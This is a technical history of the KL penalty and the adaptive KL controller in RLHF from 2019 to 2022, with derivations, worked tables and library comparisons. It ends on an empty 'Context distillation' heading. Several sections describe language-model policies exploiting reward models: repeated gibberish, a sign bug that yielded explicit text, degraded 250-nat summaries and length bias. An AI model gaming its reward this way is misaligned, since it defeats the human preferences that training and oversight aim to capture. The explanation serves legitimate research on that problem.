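# How early RLHF pipelines kept language models close to a reference model, 2019 to 2022

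## Preference training and the penalty for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers first train the model on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), after which it can continue almost any passage in the style of that text. RLHF then shifts the model toward the continuations that people prefer. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's use on language models to work at OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI released InstructGPT in early 2022 and ChatGPT, trained with nearly the same procedure, at the end of that year.

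In these early systems, one part of the training objective pushed the model toward higher ratings, while another pulled it back toward the behavior it had learned by imitation. Here, the *policy* is the model under training, viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The *reference model* is the frozen earlier model from which designers measured the policy's distance. An *anchor* is any device that keeps the policy close to imitation, most commonly a penalty on distance from the reference model.

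### The training pipeline

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set out the procedure that later work built on. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

Many pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the pretrained model learns to imitate human-written demonstrations. SFT later became the standard first step, but in 2019 it was optional. Ziegler and colleagues trained some summarisers on human-written summaries first and applied preference training directly to the pretrained model for others. For the style tasks, they gave the model extra next-token training on books so that it would write fiction before preference training began.

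To collect human comparisons, the researchers showed labelers a prompt with four sampled responses and asked them to pick the best. They had tried asking for scores from 1 to 10, but people could not give them consistently. Even the simpler choice was noisy. Two authors picked the same response about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and authors and hired labelers agreed less often. The style tasks needed about 5,000 comparisons, and the summarisation runs used up to 60,000.

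The researchers used these choices to train a *reward model*, a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a number, r(x,y), for a response y to a prompt x. Training raised the score of the chosen response relative to the other three. They then rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's output, so a score of 1 is one standard deviation above the reference model's average.

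In the last stage, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Each run covered two million responses, but the reward model was trained on at most 60,000 human choices, so the policy was likely to produce responses that revealed any mistake in the scoring.

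Ziegler and colleagues showed that without a penalty for leaving the reference model, a policy can learn to produce gibberish that earns a high reward. They used PPO to train a policy against a classifier that stood in for human judgment and had been trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The policy answered every prompt they printed with the same string of words, including "easily easily easily!". The classifier gave this output an average score of about +8, which corresponds to 99.97% confidence that the text is positive. When they added a bonus for varied output, the text became more varied but was still gibberish.

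### KL divergence and the penalised reward

The usual measure of distance from the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and ρ(y|x) for the probability under the reference model. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, and ten nats to a factor of about 22,000.

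Swapping the two models changes the KL divergence, so it is not a true distance. As Lambert explains, the average runs over the policy's own samples, so the penalty is large where the policy puts probability on text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. It is small where the policy merely stops producing something. If a policy drops nine-tenths of the reference model's output, measured by probability, and keeps the remaining tenth in its original proportions, the divergence is only log 10, or 2.3 nats. The penalty is therefore much better at keeping out strange text than at preserving variety.

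Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the log-ratio, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward model's score, and trained the policy on the result:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's responses, equals β times the KL divergence. The KL coefficient β is therefore the reward deducted per nat of divergence, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

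The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum and the penalty can be calculated separately for each token. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Hugging Face's reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, gives a small example with real GPT-2 numbers. The prompt is "usually" and the response is the three tokens ", he would". Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every penalty is zero. After one update, the log-probabilities might look like those in the table below. Its last two columns use β = 0.15, the starting value in the reproduction, and a reward-model score of 0.4, which is added only at the final token.

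| Token | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Difference | Penalty term (−0.15 × difference) | Reward for the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "," | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | +0.0497 | 0.0497 |
| "he" | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | +0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| "would" | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | +0.6351 | −0.0953 | 0.3047 |
| Whole response | −12.1883 | −11.9273 | +0.2610 | −0.0392 | 0.3609 |

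The policy is about 30% more likely than the reference model to produce this response (e^0.261 ≈ 1.30). The penalty is about 0.039, which reduces the reward from 0.4 to 0.361. The first two tokens have small negative penalties, which raise the reward, because the policy gives them less probability than the reference model does. The penalty for a whole response can also be negative, but the average over many of the policy's own samples cannot, and training uses that average.

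Hugging Face omits the penalty's minus sign in this example, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. The table uses the sign from Ziegler and colleagues' formula.

### The policy that the penalty aims at

With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has an exact form:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation, which Lambert gives in full, is short. Training maximises the average of r minus β times the KL divergence. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

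$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}.$$

The reward term can be moved inside the logarithm as a factor multiplying ρ. The expression then equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution π_opt above, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is π_opt.

The formula reweights the reference model ρ by multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Some later authors interpret this as a Bayesian update with ρ as the prior. A response with zero probability under ρ stays at zero whatever its score. As β grows, the policy approaches ρ, and as β shrinks toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses with nonzero probability under ρ.

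Suppose β = 0.15 and the reference model produces response A a thousand times as often as response B. For B to become as common as A, its score must be higher by 0.15 × log 1000, or about 1.04, which is roughly one standard deviation of the normalised reward. A lead of that size is easily achievable, so a preferred but unusual phrasing can overtake the usual one. A string of gibberish whose log-probability under the reference model is 100 nats below that of an ordinary sentence would need a lead of 15 standard deviations. A reward model can make errors that large on text far from its training data, but smaller errors would not make the gibberish as common as the sentence.

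The same formula shows that the penalty does little to limit some reward model errors. If the reward model overrates a kind of response that the reference model already produces fairly often, the exponential factor multiplies the probability of that response as it would any other, and the penalty for the increase is small.

Training does not necessarily reach the optimum, either. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward for a smaller, 124-million-parameter model by sampling many continuations from ρ and reweighting them by the exponential factor. After two million training responses, the budget of their main experiments, PPO's policies still earned clearly less than this estimate at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at larger divergences because the responses that matter there are too rare under ρ to sample.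 The trained policies of this period therefore depended on both β and when training stopped.

### PPO's clipping is a different limit

PPO has its own way of discouraging large policy changes, which is easy to confuse with the penalty for leaving the reference model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed the algorithm for simulated robots and Atari games, where the policy starts from random behaviour and there is no pretrained model to stay near. They worried that one batch of data could produce a destructively large update. PPO compares the probability of each action under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the batch. Once a change that improves the objective moves this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further change in that direction.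 This "clipping" removes the incentive to move further but does not impose a hard bound, so a ratio can still end up outside the range.

After each batch, PPO takes the updated policy as its new point of comparison, so clipping limits the change within each batch but not the total change across batches. If a token's probability starts small enough and rises by the full 20% (0.18 nats) in every batch, it is about 9,000 times higher after 50 batches. On the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained for about 1,950 batches, using two million responses in batches of 1,024. The KL penalty measures distance from the same frozen ρ throughout training. Their gibberish run used PPO and lacked only this penalty, which is direct evidence that clipping and the penalty are not interchangeable.

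The terminology is confusing. Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO with a KL penalty and a coefficient β, but their penalty measures divergence from the policy just before the update. A Hugging Face note on how OpenAI's code changes β during training likewise describes the quantity as the divergence from the "previous policy", whereas Ziegler and colleagues' formula measures it from ρ.

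For language models, the KL penalty for leaving the reference model is arguably more important than clipping. Lambert points out that many practitioners now take only one gradient step per batch, so the policy can't move away from the one that collected the data before the update, and clipping never takes effect. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so both clipping and the penalty could affect their runs. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026.

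### Where the penalty came from

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI credit the penalty to two earlier papers led by Natasha Jaques. She had taken the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from some prior behaviour.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied a KL penalty to melody generation. They trained a recurrent neural network on 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy, and used reinforcement learning to make a second copy follow rules of composition, such as staying in key, repeating motifs and not repeating a single note too many times. Their objective was the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy. Multiplying this by c gives Ziegler and colleagues' objective, with c in place of β.

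Jaques and colleagues added the penalty because they distrusted both sources of guidance. A network trained only on data wandered and repeated itself, while a hand-written reward captured only part of what makes a tune pleasant. Earlier researchers had started with imitation and then let reinforcement learning overwrite it, but Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep what the network had learned from imitation. In the pretrained network's output, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. Under the new training almost none did, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone drifted until its choices were about as good as random picks from the 38 possible actions, as measured by the frozen copy of the pretrained network.

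A second experiment in the same paper, on molecules written as strings of characters, was less successful. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The model could also exploit the reward by writing long chains of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add penalties by hand to stop this. Carbon was already very common under the pretrained network, so the penalty for leaving that network did little to prevent the drift toward it. This was a practical example of the gap in the optimal-policy formula, three years before anyone tried the method on GPT-2.

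Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) turned to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on signs of enjoyment in users' replies, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer conversations, plus a reward for asking questions. They explained the penalty's two terms separately. The log ρ term rewards the policy for realistic text, and the −log π term works like a bonus for variety, which matters because dialogue models tend to collapse into a few stock replies.

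Without the penalty, the bot trained by Jaques and colleagues asked a question at every turn and ran each reply to the 30-token maximum, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With it, the bot was polite and cheerful and wrote plausible English. People who chatted with both versions rated the penalised one higher for quality, though still low, at 2.4 against 1.9 on a seven-point scale. According to a footnote, the newly trained bot drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model but did not get higher quality ratings. The penalty had preserved the quality learned through imitation, and the researchers attributed the lack of further improvement to rewards that did not fully cover what makes a conversation good.

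Ziegler and colleagues kept the penalty but replaced the hand-picked signals with a reward model trained on explicit human comparisons. They also replaced the small recurrent network with GPT-2, a much stronger language model, as the reference. They either fixed β in advance or varied it during training to reach a chosen divergence from the reference model.

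## The adaptive KL controller of 2019

A fixed KL coefficient sets the price of leaving the reference model, but it does not settle how far the policy will go. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences. (The seed determines the chance events in a run, such as which responses the policy samples.)

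This made runs hard to compare. A policy can usually earn more reward by moving further from the reference model, so a higher score could mean that the policy had learned more from the human labels or only that it had drifted further. Much of the 2019 paper consists of such comparisons, for example between models trained on 5,000 labels and on 20,000. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it.

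Finding the right β by hand would have been awkward, because the KL divergence can respond sharply to a modest change in β. As an illustration, suppose the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Multiplying that distribution by e^(r/β), as the optimal-policy formula requires, shifts its mean by 1/β. The KL divergence is half the square of the shift, or 1/(2β²), which is 22 nats at β = 0.15 and 50 nats at β = 0.1. The actual divergences were different, because real scores don't stay normal that far into the tail and real runs stopped short of the optimum.

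### How the rule works

After each batch, the controller takes the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model ρ and calculates how far it is from the target, as a fraction of the target. It clips this fraction to the range from −0.2 to 0.2 and changes β in proportion. With D for the measured divergence and D* for the target, the rule is

$$e=\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{D}{D^{*}}-1;\;-0.2;\;0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=(1+K_\beta\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}.$$

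Ziegler and colleagues set the gain K_β to 0.1, so one update can change β by at most 2%. The table shows a single update from β = 0.15 with a target of 6 nats.

| Measured KL (nats) | Error before clipping | Error after clipping | New β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.1470 |
| 5.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1485 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1500 |
| 6.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1515 |
| 12 | +1.0 | +0.2 | 0.1530 |
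| 60 | +9.0 | +0.2 | 0.1530 |

When the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 12 nats, twice the target, one update raises β from 0.15 to 0.153. This 2% increase is the maximum, so β rises by the same amount at 60 nats. At this rate, doubling β takes about 35 updates, because 1.02 to the power of 35 is about 2. The style-task runs had about 1,950 updates each, so a doubling takes a little under 2% of a run.

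The paper calls this a "log-space proportional controller". Multiplying β by a factor is the same as adding to its logarithm, and the amount added is roughly proportional to the error until the error reaches the clipping limit. β can therefore never become negative. It also changes whenever the divergence is off target, so it can settle only at a value that keeps the divergence on target.

Designers choose a target KL divergence in nats, and the controller adjusts the penalty coefficient β during training to reach it. If the policy reached its optimum, β would equal the extra reward available from one more nat of divergence. The policy would also not depend on the scale of the reward. If every score doubled, the controller would settle at twice the β and the policy would be the same, whereas a fixed β would become half as strong relative to the reward.

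### The 2017 penalty that it resembles

The idea of adjusting β to keep the divergence near a target came from the PPO paper. Schulman and colleagues explained there that it is hard to find a single fixed coefficient that works across different problems, or even throughout one problem, since conditions change as the policy learns. Their algorithm runs several passes of training on a batch and then measures the divergence d. It halves β if d is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if d is above 1.5 times the target. They chose the values 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the results did not depend much on them.

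The 2017 rule takes the KL divergence in the opposite order, averaging over the old policy's actions. Its targets were small, between 0.003 and 0.03 nats, because it measures distance from the policy just before the update rather than from a frozen reference model.

This difference probably explains why the 2017 rule could double β in a single step while the 2019 rule had to change it gradually. In the 2017 scheme, the distance starts again from zero at each update, so a new β shows its effect almost at once. Distance from a frozen reference model accumulates over hundreds of updates, and a policy that has gone too far needs many more to come back. If the controller doubled β every time, ten updates above the target would make the penalty about a thousand times stronger before the policy had much chance to respond. Ziegler and colleagues do not discuss their choice of a gradual rule.

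In its original setting, the adaptive penalty had performed only slightly better than a fixed penalty and worse than clipping. Schulman and colleagues compared the three methods on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. The best adaptive penalty averaged 0.74, the best fixed penalty 0.72, and clipping 0.82. The researchers kept the adaptive penalty in the paper mainly as a baseline.

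### The released code, and a mistaken description of it

OpenAI's public code for the 2019 paper writes the rule with a "horizon" H in place of the gain:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\left(1+e\cdot\frac{n}{H}\right),$$

where n is the number of responses in the batch and H is 10,000. With the paper's batch size of 1,024, n/H is 0.1024, nearly the same as the paper's gain of 0.1.

The launch settings in the public code were a little different. *Preference learning for ABC music generation*, by the writer and independent researcher gwern (2019), includes a patch that replaced them with settings for generating Irish tunes in a text notation. The original lines, visible in the patch, specify batches of 512 and a run of one million responses. The gain is then only 0.051, and β can change by about 1% per update. At either batch size, β needs about 35,000 responses to double. The same is true for gwern's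 batches of 18, each of which could move β by less than 0.04%. The horizon form thus keeps the controller's speed per response steady when someone changes the batch size.

The Hugging Face reproduction quotes this code correctly but describes the divergence as measured from the previous policy, which would make it the 2017 rule. The version on ICLR Blogposts repeats the mistake. The documentation for PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, which reimplements the same code, defines the divergence as the KL between the newest policy and the initial one.

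Measurements from the original code also rule out the other reading. Hugging Face logged the code's first two passes over the data and found that the policy had diverged from the reference model by about 0.0004 nats per token, or less than 0.01 nats over a 24-token response. With a target of 6, a divergence that small would lower β at every update, and at the paper's rate β would fall below 1% of its initial value within 250 updates.

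### Targets and the reference model

Ziegler and colleagues used the controller for the two style tasks. The policy read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a large collection of books, and wrote the next 24. The KL targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. At 0.25 nats per token, the policy gives each token it writes a probability about 1.3 times as high as the reference model does, on a geometric average. Multiplied over all 24 tokens, the ratio is about 400 for vivid description and about 22,000 for positive sentiment.

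For summarisation, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" went back to fixed coefficients, β = 0.1 for news articles and β = 0.03 for Reddit posts, without explaining the change. With scores normalised to a standard deviation of 1, a gain of one standard deviation in reward offset 10 nats of divergence for news articles and 33 nats for Reddit posts. The comparisons between summarisation models therefore lacked the controller's safeguard against unequal divergence. In one odd result, labelers preferred the Reddit summariser trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which the paper attributes to noise. Unequal divergence may have contributed, but the paper does not report how far each summariser had diverged from the reference model.

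The reference model for the style tasks had extra training on BookCorpus, so it kept the policy close to prose fiction rather than to general web text. The researchers also lowered its sampling temperature to 0.7 to improve sample quality, which meant dividing the model's logits (its raw output scores) by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power of 1/0.7, about 1.43, and rescaling, so a token that was 10 times as likely as another became about 27 times as likely.

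They built this sharpening into both the reference model and the starting policy, so it also affected the penalty. The policy received a larger penalty for unusual words than it would have under the unsharpened book model. When Hugging Face left out the division by temperature in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

### What the penalised policies gained

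In a mock sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human judges with a classifier of Amazon reviews, so they could measure the reward exactly. They used the controller to hold a 124-million-parameter model at a KL divergence of 8 nats from the reference model. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and ran five seeds at each setting. With 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. All these runs had the same KL target, so differences in their reward mostly reflect differences between the reward models.

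In their plot, reward rose with KL divergence, and the text became less natural as both increased. The gap between the trained policies and the optimum helps explain why β alone had been such a poor guide, because a policy that has not reached the optimum when training stops can be almost anywhere. The number of reference-model samples needed to estimate the optimum grows roughly as e raised to the KL. A few thousand are enough at 8 nats, but 20 nats would take hundreds of millions.

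The runs without a KL penalty used an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats to encourage varied output, but it did not prevent gibberish. The bonus supplied only the −log π term of the penalty and lacked the log ρ term, the only one with information about which responses are English.

Labelers compared continuations of 1,024 book excerpts from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons and from the same model before preference training. A majority of three labelers preferred the trained model's continuations 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, notes that the same labelers' choices had trained the models. The paper calls that kind of evaluation "perilous", since it can confirm that a model has learned the labelers' preferences without confirming that those preferences are the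 right ones. The result also covers only one KL target per task, so it doesn't show whether 6 and 10 nats were good choices or merely adequate.

Increasing the number of labelled comparisons from 5,000 to 20,000 made little difference. The model trained on 5,000 beat the one trained on 20,000 48% of the time on the sentiment task and 47% on the description task. These near-ties are easier to interpret than the summarisation results because the models shared a KL target.

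The printed samples show how preference training used the KL budget. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. Before preference training, the model's three continuations are ordinary greetings and questions. Afterward, the constable smiles in all three. Seven of the nine sentiment continuations printed for the trained model contain a smile, compared with none of the nine from the original model.

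People in novels smile fairly often, so the KL penalty only weakly discourages the policy from adding smiles. If the reference model put a smile in 5% of its continuations and the policy put one in 80%, the change would add only about 1.9 nats of KL. The labelers had asked for happy text and got it, in fluent English, but the KL target did little to keep the policy from using one low-KL way of making text happy in nearly every continuation.

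### The sign error

While working on the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues reorganised their code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, such a bug is usually harmless. The policy maximises the score minus the penalty, so reversing the sign of both turns the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the reference model. The policy then produces incoherent text, and anyone who reads the output can tell that something is wrong.

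This bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. For the penalty, the two reversals cancelled, and it went on pulling the policy toward natural language. The score from the reward model stayed upside down. The policy was in effect maximising

$$-r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)},$$

and the best policy for this objective is the reference model reweighted by e^(−r/β). It writes the same kind of prose as before, except that the responses people dislike most are now the ones whose probability grows fastest.

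The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as "strongly negative", even when the mood was cheerful, so these were what people disliked most. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt it was continuing. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested that labelers should have something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

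"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" calls the bug remarkable because the output was "not gibberish but maximally bad". The bug is also the paper's clearest evidence that the KL penalty protects fluency. The reference model had learned from books, some of which contain explicit scenes, so the policy could produce similar text at a moderate KL divergence from it. The penalty kept the prose fluent but did not determine whether the policy produced what the labelers wanted or the opposite. Without the penalty, the same mistake in the reward would have produced nonsense.

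### How the controller can fail

The controller changes β slowly, and at first in the wrong direction. At the beginning of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so the divergence is zero and β falls by 2% at each update until the divergence reaches 80% of its target. If that takes 50 updates, β drops from 0.15 to about 0.055. The policy then approaches the target quickly under a weak KL penalty, and it will tend to overshoot before β can recover. Overshooting matters less in a run of 1,950 updates than in a short one, which may end before the divergence has settled.

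A stronger penalty can also become the policy's main training signal. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, tested PPO with and without the controller on a 125-million-parameter model, using Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless dialogue. With the controller and an initial β of 0.05, the reward-model score rose, then began to fall partway through training. They attribute the fall to the penalty, which came to dominate the reward because the policy had moved so far from its starting point.

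The average penalty is β times the KL divergence, and the controller raises β once the divergence passes the target. If a policy drifts from 6 nats to 12, its penalty doubles immediately, and it reaches four times the original if the policy stays there long enough for β to double. At some point, the policy can plausibly improve its total reward most easily by giving up some of the score and moving back toward the reference model.

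Zhu and colleagues blame the controller for PPO's occasional collapses and propose APA, a new algorithm with a fixed coefficient and a squared-error loss. Their evidence against the controller is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The comparison used one small model and one seed. They also saw instability without the controller, and with a six-billion-parameter model, PPO controlled the divergence slightly better than APA did. The run with no KL control reached a higher reward-model score at a much larger divergence, but a high score is a poor guide to quality far from the reference model.

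Another of their experiments, on answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, also used a target of 6 nats, but the answers could be up to 128 tokens long. For a full-length answer, that is 0.05 nats per token, about a fifth of what Ziegler and colleagues had allowed for vivid description. The target applies to the whole response, so it allows less divergence per token as responses get longer. gwern had partly accounted for this in 2019 by raising the target to 25 nats for tunes of 256 tokens.

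The divergence can also jump for reasons unrelated to β. Hugging Face traced one such problem to Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into changes in the model's parameters. Adam divides each change by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. OpenAI's 2019 code used the TensorFlow version, where that constant stays the same throughout training. In the PyTorch version, the constant is effectively much smaller at the start of training, about 30 times smaller at the first step with the usual settings, so parameters with small gradients change more.

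The same nominal settings thus gave different training runs. After the first two passes, PyTorch's Adam had moved the policy about six times as far as TensorFlow's, measured by approximate KL divergence. One token had become 1.8 times as likely with PyTorch, while the largest increase with TensorFlow was 1.2 times. The difference disappeared when Hugging Face rewrote Adam in the TensorFlow style.

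With the smallest GPT-2, final performance was about the same with either version. With the largest, GPT-2 XL, the PyTorch version produced spikes in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 nats in one seed on the sentiment task, against a target of 6. Hugging Face used the public code's target of 6 for both style tasks, not the paper's 10 for sentiment. Early spikes are a problem for the controller because they occur while β is still falling from its initial value.

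A fixed coefficient does not protect against bad text either. Hugging Face also tried the Reddit summarisation task and found the training brittle. One printed summary mostly repeats the sentence "We're dating now". The reward model gave it +2.09. Its divergence from the reference model was 19.45 nats, but the penalty subtracted less than 0.6, leaving a total of +1.50. These figures imply a β of 0.03, the value in the 2019 paper.

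### The controller in open-source libraries

Other researchers adopted the rule largely unchanged. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) kept the same clip but generally doubled the gain to 0.2, so β could change by up to 4% per update and double in about 18 updates. Zhu and colleagues took their PPO settings from CarperAI's trlX library and added the 2019 controller.

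Hugging Face's widely used TRL library included the controller up to version 0.11.4. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert reports that the developers removed it when they rewrote the library. Open-instruct, another training library, uses a constant β of 0.05. According to Lambert, most recent work uses a small fixed coefficient or, for many reasoning models, no KL penalty.

PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils*, from version 0.8 of the TorchRL library, still offers the controller, alongside a constant alternative. It uses OpenAI's formula with different inputs. TorchRL averages the divergence over tokens, so a target of 6 would allow 6 nats per token, 24 times the 2019 allowance for description. It also counts batches, whereas OpenAI's code counted responses. If a user updated after every batch and kept the horizon at 10,000, β could change by at most 0.002%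 per update. With the published settings, the penalty would therefore hardly adapt, and the policy would probably never reach the target.

LightRFT, a newer library from the group OpenDILab, also has a version of the 2019 controller, as OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* shows. And *PowerGenie* (2026), a project that trains a model to design electrical power converters, uses a close relative:

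$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,\exp\big(\alpha\,(D_{\mathrm{KL}}-D_{\text{target}})\big).$$

Here α sets how fast β changes. The rule uses the error in nats rather than as a fraction of the target, and it doesn't clip the error, so a large error produces a correspondingly large correction. *PowerGenie* instead sets a minimum and a maximum for β itself. The maximum would limit the runaway penalty that Zhu and colleagues described, but if it is too low, the policy can exceed its target.

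## Fixed penalties and the choice of reference model, 2020 to 2022

In their main RLHF projects between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic set β by hand and kept it constant throughout a run, instead of letting the 2019 controller vary it. Whereas some of the 2019 reference models simply continued text, the later ones already did roughly what the researchers wanted. They had learned to imitate human examples of the task or their own behaviour under a prompt.

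The choice of reference model determines which changes in behavior add to the KL divergence. Suppose a pretrained model follows a Reddit post with a usable summary 1% of the time and otherwise continues with comments or another post. A policy that writes only those summaries, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from that model before it has learned anything about which summaries people prefer. If the reference model always writes usable summaries, those 4.6 nats disappear, and any divergence comes from choosing among summaries.

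### A reference model trained on human summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI adopted both practices in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They wanted models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Many Reddit users add a short summary, labelled "TL;DR", to a long post, and the researchers collected about 123,000 posts with summaries of suitable length. They fine-tuned models in the style of GPT-3 to predict these summaries. They initialised both the policy and the reward model from the resulting SFT model and used a frozen copy of it as the reference in the same penalised reward that Ziegler and colleagues had used.

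"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) set the KL penalty coefficient, β, to 0.05 in both main runs, which used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The reward model's scores were on a log-odds scale, so if one summary scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts that a labeler will prefer it 73% of the time. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 20 nats from the reference model cancels a gain of one point.

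Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It works as an entropy bonus, encouraging the policy to explore and discouraging it from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy from producing summaries that are too different from those the reward model was trained on.

The argument about the reward model's training data depends on the choice of reference model. Many of the comparisons the reward model was trained on involved summaries from SFT models or from the posters themselves, so a policy close to the SFT model produced the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. A pretrained model would have been a worse reference, since much of what it writes after a Reddit post isn't a summary.

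Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. Part of the gain came from length, because the policies had learned to write close to the 48-token limit. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for the policies over the posters' summaries by about 5 percentage points, leaving the larger policy at about 65%.

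The reward model itself was biased towards longer summaries. The researchers had people edit summaries to improve them. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The KL penalty probably did little to counter this bias, since slightly longer summaries are not unusual for the SFT model.

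### Overoptimization, as rated by people

Overoptimization means pushing the reward model's score up until the quality people care about falls. To measure it directly, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying β so that the policies ended up at different KL divergences from the SFT model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

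With light optimisation, the summaries improved. As the policies moved further from the reference model, the labelers' ratings dropped below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The researchers show the turning point on a graph but do not give a number for it. The policy furthest from the reference model had a KL divergence of about 250 nats.

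Over a 48-token summary, 250 nats is 5.2 nats per token, so the policy gives a typical token of its own output about 180 times the probability that the SFT model does. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, the factor was about 1.5.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* shows eight summaries from this policy. One begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and three question marks in a row, and most end with a plea for help such as "pls halp". The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, as the researchers point out, whereas the 2019 policy trained without a penalty ignored its prompts completely.

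At β = 0.05, a divergence of 250 nats would reduce the reward by 12.5 points. If one summary scored 12.5 points higher than another, the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer it would be more than 99.999%. The main runs were therefore unlikely to drift that far from the reference model.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared PPO with a simpler method, best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of outputs without any further training, and its KL divergence from the SFT model is

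$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

or about 3.2 nats for N = 64. At the same average reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be about equally good, but PPO's policy was further from the SFT model. Some of PPO's divergence thus made no difference to either the score or the quality, and a KL figure alone can't tell anyone how much harm optimisation has done.

### Context distillation

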